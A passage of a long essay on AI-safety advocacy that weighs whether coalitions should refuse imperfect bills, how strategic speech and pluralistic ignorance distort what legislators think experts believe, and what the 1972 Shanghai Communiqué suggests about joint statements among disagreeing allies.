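Leicht liked the draft but admitted that it would probably never pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. Leicht worried mainly about what other politicians would learn from Trahan's treatment. A politician who cared about catastrophic risk but disagreed with the alliance about privacy or copyright might conclude that proposing a compromise would lead to an attack ad against her. He also called both tactical choices reasonable in themselves, and blamed the shortage of other safety organizations more than the organizations that had made those choices.

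ARI can answer part of this well from its record. Rocco reports in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* that its state program covers threats to workers, children and families as well as risks from advanced AI. ARI may therefore have refused because it wanted to keep the state laws itself, not because its partners insisted. Leicht offered his account of the alliance's thinking only "as far as I can tell", and nobody has published the private discussions that could settle the matter.

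Safety concerns alone also gave reason to oppose the draft. Bullock admired the framework but judged the whole draft worse than nothing as written. State laws had proved much easier to pass than federal ones, and he expected states to adopt stronger rules between 2027 and 2029 as the dangers became harder to deny. Preemption would block those laws and might lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but too weak for later models. He also noticed gaps in the framework. It wasn't clear that a company would have to do anything when an auditor found its precautions inadequate, and employees who reported a serious danger that broke no law would have no protection.

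Bullock and Leicht disagreed most sharply about whether the allies could ever accept a deal. Bullock thought that if the draft clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk with federal equivalents, most of the safety community would support it or stay neutral, and so would other opponents such as child-safety advocates. If so, the alliance was objecting to the terms of the draft rather than to making any deal. Leicht doubted that most of the allies would make a deal at all. Nobody had tested this by June 2026, because the draft's wording was too vague to count as the narrow offer Bullock had in mind.

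### When refusing pays

Suppose Cleo, who wants independent testing of AI models, runs a safety group allied with a parents' group and a union. Congress offers a testing law that would override state rules on chatbots and workplace software. Compared with keeping the present laws, the deal is worth 2 to Cleo's group and −3 to each of her allies. If her group refuses, it has a probability p of getting a later deal worth 6, and otherwise gets nothing. Refusing is better when

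6p > 2, or p > 1/3.

Cleo also has to consider what would happen to the alliance. If accepting the deal would end it, and the alliance is worth A to her group in other fights, such as blocking the next moratorium, then refusing is better when

6p + A > 2, or p > (2 − A)/6.

If A is 1, Cleo should refuse as long as a better deal has more than a one-in-six chance. If A is more than 2, she should refuse even if she is certain that no better deal will ever come. But she has to be careful not to count the alliance twice, because p already includes any help it gives her in winning the later deal.

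Her allies' preferences affect p too. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Congress will offer the better deal, but only a 40% chance that the parents and the union would then agree to it, and Cleo won't accept without them. Her chance of getting it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, which is below one third. This is the most serious problem Leicht raised. If the allies would reject any bill with preemption, and Congress won't pass one without it, then waiting can't bring a better deal, however popular AI safety becomes.

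A later deal may also come too late to matter. If Cleo thinks there is an even chance of that, the later deal is worth only 3 to her on average, and p would have to exceed two thirds. An ally who expects dangerous systems within three years therefore has more reason to accept an imperfect deal than one who expects them in twenty, provided she thinks the deal would help at all. Bullock's example of the harm from delay was the government's decision in June 2026 to use export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Without a statute, he expected officials to keep improvising in this way.

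A coalition that accepts now might still get the better deal later. If there is a one-in-four chance that Congress would later improve the law from 2 to 6, accepting is worth 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, and refusing is better only if p exceeds one half. Trahan's office argued that the three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to return to the subject, but Bullock feared that the first law would stay in place.

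These numbers are invented, but they help to distinguish disagreements that people treat as one when they argue about "selling out". Two people who agree that the deal is worth 2 may disagree about p, the alliance's value, or how much time is left. Bullock judged the actual draft to be worth less than nothing, and on that judgement the arithmetic was unnecessary because such a deal should be refused even if no other will follow.

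Cleo can also try to change the offer. If Congress narrowed the preemption clause so that the chatbot and workplace rules survived, the deal might still be worth 2 to her and no longer harm her allies. Bullock proposed roughly this, and Cleo could ask for it without waiting for a new Congress.

### The next offer

The sponsors revised their offer within weeks, introducing the safety core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it an improvement but still objected to preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. In a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy said the sponsors had closed gaps and added "new teeth".

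This is some evidence that refusing the first draft did not end the bargaining. It is weaker evidence that the ads improved the bill, since Trahan and Obernolte had said from the start that they would revise it after comments. It also doesn't resolve Leicht's worry about other politicians, because there is no record of the ones who never proposed a compromise.

Trahan published a summary of another version on 19 November, with the full text still to come. By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. Late in November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Congress was weighing a federal floor. Carson had accused the first draft of replacing such a floor with a ceiling. CCIA was still asking for a single national rulebook.

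Anyone who refused in June because they expected waiting to help them could be encouraged by this. But Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a much stronger law would need many Republican votes. By early December Congress had passed neither the draft nor its successor.

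### What a refusal tells a legislator

The allies had never needed to agree on how to rank chatbot laws, workplace rules and audits of the most advanced models. Once a bill offered to trade some of these for others, each group whose laws were at risk had a reason to oppose it, however good the bill's audit requirements were. In a coalition that wants to stay together, such an objection works as a veto. The groups deceived nobody by leaving the ranking unstated in 2025, but as a result they first had to face their different priorities in public, while considering a bill and with an ad campaign already running.

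An AI safety group might refuse a bill it considers an improvement, because it expects a better one or needs to keep its partners. But a voter who hears that the group opposes the bill will naturally assume that the bill would make AI more dangerous. Leicht suspected that some sympathetic policymakers had trusted the safety groups and dismissed the draft without weighing it.

Steinhauser's statement gave such policymakers more information than ARI's did, because he told them which part of the draft he liked and which part made him refuse it. Cleo could do the same. She can honestly tell the committee to vote no because the bill would take too much from her allies. But if a member asks her whether the audits would make AI safer, she should say they would.

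## What does strategic speech do to shared knowledge?

Critics of strategic speech think it gives people a mistaken view of what AI experts in general believe, even when no individual speaker deceives anyone. This kind of mistake is much harder to correct than a mistake about one group. A legislator who misunderstands a group's refusal to support a bill can ask the group what it meant. She can't ask every expert, and the ones she reaches may be just as wrong about what their colleagues believe.

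### The epistemic commons

The epistemic commons is the shared stock of testimony, terms and trust that a society uses to work out what is true. People depend on it more than they realize. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi's *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* describes a study in which people rated how well they understood zippers, flush toilets and similar objects. Many then couldn't explain how the objects worked and drastically lowered their ratings. Joshi suggests that we feel we know something when we could easily find it out from somebody else.

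He thinks social pressure damages the commons much as overfishing damages an ocean. In his main example, three engineers look after a dam. All three know that its materials and overall design are sound. One also knows that rainfall upstream has been unusually heavy, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. No single problem would make a burst likely, but the three together do. The town dislikes doubters, so each engineer keeps her worry to herself, which seems sensible because, as far as she knows, the dam will hold. It bursts, even though the engineers had enough evidence between them to predict this and each reasoned well from what she knew.

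AI advocates who keep quiet often also want to avoid helping their opponents, so they more closely resemble another of Joshi's characters, Alice. She agrees with her political allies about everything except crime, where she has good evidence against their position. She says nothing, partly to avoid trouble and partly because her evidence would help the other side, which she thinks is wrong about most things. Bob does the same about the minimum wage and Claire about abortion. All three are protecting positions they might give up if they pooled their evidence.

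If a coalition avoids discussing extinction, its members could go on overestimating or underestimating the risk. Ana never has to defend her forecast that nobody will control a superintelligence, and Cleo never has to explain why she thinks ordinary engineering will be enough. If either has made an error, her allies are best placed to notice it, but they have agreed not to raise the subject.

Joshi concludes that people have a duty to reveal their evidence despite social pressure, unless doing so demands too great a sacrifice. He regards anyone who never does this as a free rider, much as Bok regarded liars, but he allows people to choose when to speak up. By his standard, Ana could talk only about accidents at one hearing without failing in her duty, but doing so at every hearing for ten years would be hard to excuse.

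### How an opinion drops out of sight

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the social scientist Timur Kuran studied how people hide what they want. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his distinction between a private preference, which someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference, which she conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

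Not everyone who speaks mildly about AI is falsifying a preference. Ana does so if she tells the committee that testing is all she wants, but not if she supports the testing bill and leaves her larger aim unstated. She may also be motivated by winning votes rather than by fear of what people will think of her. But her listeners can end up with the same false belief in each case, and the consequences for public knowledge depend on what they believe.

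Suppose most AI experts want to halt the development of more powerful systems, but many publicly ask only for testing. Officials and journalists hear mainly about testing and conclude that few experts want a halt. Students entering the field read the same testimony, assume that testing is what well-informed people want, and learn the arguments for it. The experts also listen to one another, so each may come to think her view is unusual and become even less willing to express it. Eventually a colleague who calls for a halt sounds like a crank, even to people who privately agree with her.

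Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but don't know they are in the majority. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how this can get worse in a "spiral of silence", in which people who fear isolation stop expressing an opinion, and their silence makes it look even less common.

Some evidence from AI supports parts of this story. Manheim has said that he softened his own language to seem respectable, and Leahy and Alfour complained that people refused to support a halt because they thought most of the safety community opposed one. Neither account shows how many experts were holding back. The claim that newcomers absorb the milder version is conjecture, but it is plausible because they have little else to learn from.

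Kuran also argued that hidden opinions can surface suddenly and surprise everyone. Suppose ten experts all want a halt but differ in courage. The boldest will say so alone. The next will speak once one other person has, the next once two have, and so on up to the most timid, who waits for nine. Once the boldest speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken. But if the second expert waits for two others instead of one, the boldest speaks and nobody follows. An observer hears ten experts call for a halt in the first case and only one in the second, although all ten want it in both.

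So the number of people calling for something can be very different from the number who want it. A sudden burst of public concern, like the one Manheim described, also doesn't prove that many people have changed their minds. They may have held the opinion for years and only spoken up once they heard enough others express it.

### A hundred experts and one listener

Suppose a legislator knows that either 60 or 20 of a hundred AI experts privately want a halt, and she thinks the two numbers are equally likely. She is trying to find out how many experts want a halt, which is a separate question from whether they are right.

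All hundred sign a statement that AI companies should test their models. They would all have signed it whichever number was correct, so she still thinks there is a 50% chance that 60 want a halt.

Now suppose she picks five of the experts at random, they all answer frankly, and three say they want a halt. If the true number is 60, the probability of this result is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.346. If it is 20, the probability is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or about 0.051. Her belief that 60 want a halt rises to

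0.346 / (0.346 + 0.051) ≈ 87%.

This treats the five answers as independent. Allowing for the fact that she can't pick the same expert twice raises the figure to 88%.

Suppose instead that 60 experts do want a halt, but half of them don't say so. If the legislator listens to all hundred, she will hear 30 call for one. If she assumes that everyone else is against it, she will conclude that the true number is 20, because 30 is much closer to 20 than to 60. If she listened to only ten, she would typically hear three call for a halt, and the probability she gives to 60 would fall from 50% to about 17%. The more experts she consulted, the more confident she would become in the wrong answer.

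The silence would do much less harm if she knew about it. Suppose she knows that half of the experts who want a halt won't say so. She would then expect 30% of experts to call for a halt if 60% want one, and 10% to call for it if 20% do. If three out of ten experts called for a halt, her confidence that 60% want one would rise to about 82%.

But she could also suspect experts of hiding their views when they aren't. Suppose only 20 of the hundred experts want a halt, all hundred are frank, and two of the ten she consults ask for one. If she trusts them, she will put the chance that 60 experts want a halt at about 3%. If she thinks half of those who want a halt are hiding it, she will put that chance at about 55%. So when listeners learn that some experts speak strategically, they start to misunderstand the frank ones too, including those who sincerely think a halt is unnecessary.

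Real listeners don't consult experts at random. The experts who most want a halt may also be the most eager to meet a legislator, so she could overestimate how many of them there are. Real experts also don't divide so neatly, since many would support a halt only under certain conditions. The example shows how silence can mislead a sensible listener, but estimating how often this happens would require measuring how many experts stay silent and how listeners interpret their silence.

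### What researchers have measured

People misjudge one another's opinions. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans about major policies against climate change. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported these policies, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did, so a typical supporter would have thought she was in the minority.

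Similar mistakes are common elsewhere. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers on subjects from tax evasion to women's work. It counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this fairly generous measure, only a fifth of the beliefs studied were guessed correctly by more than half of the respondents. The mistakes mostly fell on one side of the truth, so they didn't cancel out.

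None of this proves that people misjudge one another because others stay silent. Bursztyn and Yang say that stereotypes, wishful thinking and pluralistic ignorance could each explain several of the patterns, and that most existing studies can't distinguish among them. People also tend to guess that others' opinions resemble their own, so a legislator who isn't worried about AI may assume that experts aren't either, however openly those experts speak. Most of these studies are about ordinary people's beliefs about one another, whereas the concern with AI is that officials misjudge a group of specialists.

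The direction of people's mistakes about what others believe varies too. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated the share of their compatriots who thought climate change was mainly caused by humans. In the other four they overestimated it, by 17 percentage points in China. Assuming that the public underestimates AI experts' fears would be risky, because headlines about extinction could easily have led people to overestimate them.

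*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested whether conformist talk can itself create a false impression of what a group believes. Groups of language-model agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. Afterwards, the dissenters privately estimated how many members of the group shared their opposition. Their average guess was 66%, 49% or 42%, depending on the model. The agents had inferred some agreement with the policy from a discussion in which the others went along with it. Pluralistic ignorance is supposed to arise among experts in the same way, but language models assigned opinions are a poor substitute for scientists, who have careers to protect.

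Surveys are the obvious remedy for strategic speech among AI experts, since a researcher who worries about her reputation can answer anonymously. But what the public learns from a survey depends heavily on the question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London received 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. Yet *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 77% of its respondents thought catastrophic risks should be taken seriously.

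These results are compatible, because someone can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud. A campaigner could truthfully quote the 77% and an opponent the 3%, leaving their audiences with opposite ideas of what experts think.

Letting people name several worries doesn't produce a consensus either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas that concerned them most, and only 27% chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Interviews give more detail but reach fewer people. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers disagreed about how soon it would happen and how to govern it.

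Some experts object to the surveys themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part in the 2023 survey that asked for the probability of extinction (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

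The surveys can't show how much experts conceal, because they didn't compare respondents' private answers with their own public statements. They also didn't include the legislator's question about how many experts want a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking experts in the United States and China which risks they believe in and which responses they find most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but expresses hope for some unexpected common ground.

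### The exchange of April 2026

In April 2026, several people who have worked on AI risk for years argued in public about whether members of their own community had been damaging shared knowledge. When someone asked Rob Bensinger what bad things effective altruists had done about AI, he answered on X that many of them had become "extremely strategic and game-playing" about what they said. Bensinger works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but was giving his own opinion. He accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of wanting everyone to play down their fears to avoid looking alarmist and to build influence for later. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of AI safety work.

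He argued more broadly that society depends on people regularly blurting out their views, or at least having agendas that others can understand, such as making money or helping the Democrats win. Society's ability to make sense of things erodes, he said, when many of the specialists on a subject are visibly disguising their views for complicated reasons. The legislator in the example can discount what a salesman tells her because she knows which way he is likely to exaggerate, but she doesn't know whether an AI expert is understating the danger to seem respectable, or by how much.

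Scott Alexander replied that the accusation wasn't true. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had written on his blog that he put the chance of doom at 50%, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and that he wished there were five or ten more years before AGI. According to Alexander, these people didn't believe that every plan except a pause was hopeless, which was why they hadn't said so.

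Alexander accepted that Open Philanthropy phrased things carefully, but thought that careful phrasing reached more people. Readers often told him that his way of writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off. He also accused MIRI of trying to sabotage other safety advocates' strategies and of helping to start the AI race by exciting investors about superintelligence. Bensinger called the claim about the AI race a myth.

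Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought both men were confused about who believed what. He objected that Bensinger had lumped together people with very different opinions. Shlegeris believed that Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 5%. Open Philanthropy's former AI researchers thought the risk was higher. He thought both Amodei and those researchers had been reasonably honest about this in public, and said the researchers had never pressed Shlegeris himself to play down his concerns. But he also told Alexander that some effective altruists do equivocate, and that most of Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI and so couldn't have been put off by it.

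Bensinger and Alexander each took back some of what they had written. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he had intended and for seeming to criticize everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy. He called his phrase about the "cluster" sloppy and needlessly confusing, and accepted that many of Open Philanthropy's staff had very reasonable views. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had heard several of MIRI's communications staff attack effective altruists and had wrongly assumed that this was MIRI's position.

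Bensinger stood by his criticism of Anthropic. He argued that a company should be judged by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, so having said something alarming once isn't enough. Amodei gave his 25% figure when an interviewer asked for it on stage, and Anthropic had put no urgent warning on its front page. Bensinger also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although Amodei expected very powerful AI within a few years. Amodei was arguing that lawmakers could prepare for those risks by dealing with more imminent ones first, but someone who heard only "distant" would have misunderstood how soon he expected the danger.

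This quotation is the strongest evidence in the exchange because it concerns what a particular audience heard, and readers can compare it with the speaker's own forecast. Alexander's quotations refute the idea that Karnofsky and Amodei had kept their fears secret, but neither his quotations nor Bensinger's examples show what most listeners had heard. Nobody counted Anthropic's statements or weighted them by audience.

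The evidence about private pressure was weaker still. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended much of what Bensinger had said and claimed that the funder had punished people for not communicating strategically. Shlegeris thought this misrepresented the funder's decisions. Habryka also remembered a former Open Philanthropy researcher, Ajeya Cotra, expressing ideas closer to those Bensinger criticized. Shlegeris didn't remember this. He asked ChatGPT to search her writings, and the closest match it found was her habit of adding caveats. Habryka said finding quotations would take a long time, and he was only about 75% sure the remarks were in writing.

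However, Bensinger had earlier misunderstood William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism. He concluded from MacAskill's short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MacAskill wasn't very worried and thought the leading companies were sensible. This shocked Shlegeris, because the review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". In Shlegeris's view, MacAskill put that risk at perhaps 5%, considered this far too high to accept, and regarded the companies as reckless. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often take "this will probably be fine, for this reason" to mean that a plan is guaranteed to succeed.

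So one expert badly misjudged another who had stated his concern plainly, and neither strategy nor fear caused the mistake. Listeners can misjudge experts' opinions because of what they expect to hear, and more candor won't always correct the mistake.

Amodei's opinions were even harder to determine. Alexander cited a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while Shlegeris believed Amodei's figure was below 5%. These could both be accurate, since things could go that badly through a dictatorship as well as through misaligned AI, but Bensinger pointed out that few people outside the field would know what the phrase meant. People who have followed Amodei for years disagree about what he believes, so a senator who has heard him speak once probably doesn't know.

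### Common knowledge that experts are worried

Short, weak statements can also repair some of this damage. The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 sentence about extinction by saying that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, described something very like pluralistic ignorance when he said, in a news report carried by Techyes, that even people in AI commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He called the statement a "coming-out" for those who were worried. He kept it short because he thought a list of thirty policies would dilute the message.

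If the ten experts who differ in courage have to speak one after another, a single hesitation can silence nine of them. An organizer can avoid this by collecting their signatures in private and publishing them together. The most timid expert won't speak until nine others have, so she might never write a frank essay, but she can sign once the organizer assures her that the other nine have signed.

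Publishing the names together can also create common knowledge, which frank essays on specialist blogs may not. Twenty senators could each read a different essay and become convinced that AI is dangerous, while each thinks that the other nineteen would laugh at the idea. If they all see the same list of famous scientists on the front page, each knows that the others have seen it too. Joshi uses Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes to show how much one dissenter can achieve. The crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when the child says so, everyone knows that the others have heard it, so they can all say it themselves.

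Common knowledge is especially useful to people who will act only if others do. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer slower development, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. After that, neither could say he assumed his rival wanted to go faster, although the statements committed them to nothing and both men doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

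It is unclear how much the 2023 statement changed what officials believe about experts. In the forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, one supporter reported almost always using a slide about it in talks to business leaders and government officials. That suggests the list of names was useful, but it is only one speaker's practice. Many officials may still not have heard of the statement. In the April 2026 exchange, a man who briefs European policymakers guessed that about 88% of those he dealt with had never discussed the danger with anyone. He thought the shortage of people giving such briefings was a bigger problem than the choice between frank and careful wording.

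A statement can make a false impression common knowledge as easily as a true one. If readers think the 2025 statement means that every signer wants a permanent ban, each may assume that everyone else thinks so too. A signer who wants only a delay will then find it hard to correct them all.

The legislator's problem can include both effects. Suppose she had also thought it possible that hardly any experts were worried enough to sign anything, and had considered all three possibilities equally likely. The statement with a hundred signatures would rule out the new one and leave her evenly split between 60 and 20. Five frank experts, three of whom wanted a halt, would also rule it out and would make her 87% sure that the number was 60. The frank interviews would clearly be better if she were the only person who had to be convinced, but she needs a majority to pass a law, and most of her colleagues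 won't interview five experts. The signatures let her raise the subject knowing that her colleagues have also heard that serious people are worried.

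## Can allies voice their disagreements and still work together?

When Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, some of the harshest reviews came from people who also think AI could kill everyone. They disliked its analogy with evolution or its fictional scenario, or thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too certain that superintelligence would be fatal. Other people who feared AI were dismayed, because an outsider might see natural allies criticizing the book and conclude that there was little to worry about. They asked sympathetic critics to put more emphasis on their agreement with the book.

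### The dispute over the book

One writer wanted allies to build on their areas of agreement without suppressing their disagreements. Almost everyone the writer knew in AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 1 in 20. By comparison, riding a motorcycle for a year carries about a 1 in 800 chance of death, and sailing across the Atlantic about 1 in 10,000. The writer argued that someone who believes the AI risk is that high should say the situation is insane, even if she immediately adds that she is more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky.

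A commenter made the complaint more sharply in a parable. A prisoner of war overhears the guards planning to make the prisoners dig a ditch on Thursday and then shoot them in the back. His friend objects that a shot to the head would be more reliable, that the guards wouldn't bother with a ditch, and that Friday is more likely. The friend may be right about all of this, but he has missed the point. When another reader accused the commenter of abandoning precise truth, the commenter replied that committing to say only true things doesn't settle which ones to say, at what length or how forcefully.

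That reply is correct. A reviewer who spends nine tenths of her words on a book's faults can't justify the proportion by showing that each sentence is accurate, because readers will take the proportion as a sign of what she thinks overall. But for the same reason, a reviewer who thinks the book's main argument fails must not spend nine tenths of her words on praise.

Some critics thought the main argument failed. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of them pointed out that the book doesn't argue for a "10% chance of ruin", and that he hadn't been disputing that claim. Another reader said that someone who expects a 30% chance of dystopia wants different policies from someone who is 98% sure of doom, and compared grouping them together to grouping a person who wants slightly less immigration for economic reasons with one who wants none for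 racial reasons. People who agree on the odds may still disagree about what to do. One commenter thought a selfish person would accept a 5% risk of death for a 95% chance of an immortal utopia, and another called it deeply immoral to take that risk with everybody's lives without their consent. Tegmark's two camps, one racing to superintelligence and one opposed to the race, differ in much the same way.

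One critic also objected that the request applied to only one side. If the aim was to unite everyone around what they agreed on, he said, Soares and Yudkowsky could have chosen a milder title. He soon conceded that the two cases aren't quite the same, since deciding what to say unprompted differs from deciding what to say about somebody else's book. But he still disliked the social pressure on people who disagreed to talk only about where they agreed, especially when those applying it didn't acknowledge that it was one-sided. His objection was fair, because Soares and Yudkowsky had written exactly what they believed, and a norm that lets the most alarmed people do that should let the less alarmed do it too.

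A critic can easily meet both sides' concerns. The reviewer in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* was not persuaded of the book's thesis and thought its last part "pretty bad", but he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience and hoped more people would read the book. Readers of the review learn where he agrees and where he doesn't. Another critic recommended the book to acquaintances and kept his complaints for a specialist forum. That is harmless if the complaints are about style, but if they are about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, the acquaintances would probably want to know about them.

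### What Soares recommended

Soares recommended that people "say what you believe" to broad audiences, and build as much as they can on areas of agreement when they work with potential partners. He had no interest in speaking for everyone worried about AI, and said the book and the process of writing it would have been very different if that had been the aim. He didn't ask critics to keep quiet, and he thought it perfectly reasonable for someone who had no part in drafting the book and disputed its specifics not to rally behind it. But he was happy to form a coalition with anyone who thinks the AI race is reckless and would be better stopped, even if they disagree about the chances of making superintelligence safe.

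Soares's one worry about public criticism was that when an expert says "I disagree", onlookers can easily think she is denying that the race is reckless. She may think it is reckless and mean only that a certain technical plan is more likely to work than the book suggests. Soares admitted that it is hard to complain about this without seeming to tell people to shut up, so he suggested reminding experts how common the misunderstanding is and asking those with large audiences to counter it.

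This worry seems justified. Before his dispute with Alexander in 2026, Bensinger misread MacAskill's review in this way, even though he knows the field far better than most readers do. An expert can often prevent the mistake with one sentence. Cleo, for example, could begin a review by saying that nobody should release an untested superintelligence, and then explain why she thinks engineers can build a safe one. The sentence must be true, because a reviewer who thinks the danger is negligible would mislead people by opening with alarm she doesn't feel.

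Soares's advice is less helpful when partners speak to a broad audience together, as in a joint statement, because most of them couldn't sign a text containing everything each partner believes. The writer who had asked for more emphasis on agreement offered as a model a diplomatic document whose drafters had faced the same difficulty.

### The Shanghai Communiqué

In February 1972 Richard Nixon visited China, which had not had diplomatic relations with the United States for more than twenty years. Both governments feared the Soviet Union and wanted to issue a joint statement, but they disagreed about Vietnam, Korea, Taiwan and much else.

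Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had spent nearly ten hours discussing seven drafts with Premier Zhou Enlai the previous October. According to *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002), Kissinger preferred a statement that emphasized agreement and "glided over" their differences. Zhou wanted one that was honest about those differences and avoided the "banality" and "untruthful appearance" of Soviet communiqués. Zhou's approach impressed Kissinger, and the final text follows it.

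That text, the U.S. government's *Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972*, sets out what "the U.S. side stated", then what "the Chinese side stated". The Americans promised to maintain their support for South Korea, while the Chinese firmly supported North Korea's plan for unification. The two sides also backed opposing peace proposals for Vietnam. They then acknowledged "essential differences" between their countries before listing what they shared. Both wished to reduce the danger of war, neither would seek hegemony in the Asia–Pacific region, and both would oppose any other country that did.

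Separate statements let each government show that it hadn't changed its mind about Korea or Vietnam. They also made the common part more credible, because readers could see how much else the two governments disagreed about. The statements didn't settle either dispute, and no reader would have thought they had.

On Taiwan, the negotiators also used ambiguous wording. China again stated its own position, that Taiwan was a Chinese province and its liberation an internal matter. The United States said it "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the strait believe in one China that includes Taiwan, and that it "does not challenge that position". A reader could take this as accepting China's claim or only as noting it.

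Winston Lord, who helped draft the text, describes what happened next in ADST's *Nixon Goes to China* (2013), an oral history. Secretary of State William Rogers and the diplomat Marshall Green saw the communiqué only after China's Politburo had approved it. They called it a disaster, mainly because of Taiwan. The draft mentioned American defense treaties with Japan and South Korea but not the one with Taiwan, so an embarrassed Kissinger had to reopen the negotiations, and the two sides removed every mention of treaties. Kissinger then told the reporters in Shanghai who were about to cover the communiqué that the United States would keep its defense relationship with Taiwan, in effect adding a public caveat to his own joint statement.

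Lord thought the objectors were mostly annoyed at having been left out, and that each side "had declared its positions." That was true of Korea and Vietnam. But the American position on Taiwan was unclear, and that was the issue on which American officials feared a sell-out.

The ambiguous wording helped the two governments cooperate while they still disagreed about Taiwan. Mao Zedong said that China could wait a hundred years to settle the question, and Lord says the Americans could "kick it down the road". Washington recognized Beijing in 1979, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) shows that the dispute kept coming back. The negotiators of 1978 had set aside the question of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1982 the United States assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to a date for ending the sales, then told China that it intended to reduce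 them gradually. China now says that its version of the one-China idea is a universal consensus, and Congress has urged the government to keep stressing that the American version is different.

China and the United States are still arguing over how Washington words its position on Taiwan's independence. In September 2026 Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that Beijing was pressing Washington to say explicitly that it opposed independence. In November, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), China's state news agency said Donald Trump had told Xi Jinping that the United States "does not support" independence.

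America and China didn't deceive each other in their 1972 joint statement, since both knew the wording was a compromise that left Taiwan's status open. The people of Taiwan had the most at stake but took no part in drafting it. Each government could keep acting on its own interpretation, with America selling weapons to Taiwan and China claiming the island. AI campaigners who leave "safety" ambiguous can't each act on their own interpretation, because a legislature will choose one meaning and apply it to all of them.

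The writer who brought up the communiqué admired how it laid out disagreements, but attributed its success to its focus on agreement. The drafting history suggests that Zhou's insistence on stating the differences contributed more. Still, a common enemy gave both governments a strong reason to cooperate, and one success can't show how much the format contributed.

Ana, Ben and Cleo could use the same format in a letter to their committee. In separate paragraphs, Ana would explain why she wants a permanent ban, Ben a conditional pause and Cleo independent tests. Then all three would ask for a law requiring companies to report serious accidents. The committee could correctly count three supporters for that law and one for each of the other measures. It might also take the law more seriously because people who disagree so much all want it. But an opponent could read out Ana's paragraph and ignore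 the rest.

### The London march

On 28 February 2026, several groups with different fears about AI marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The organizers included PauseAI UK, which wants a global pause in developing the most advanced systems until people know how to build them safely, and Pull the Plug, a new group that opposes the harms AI products already cause. In a press release that day, PauseAI (2026) said the marchers were demanding that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle. Pull the Plug also demanded that the government fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, and that it carry out the assemblies' decisions.

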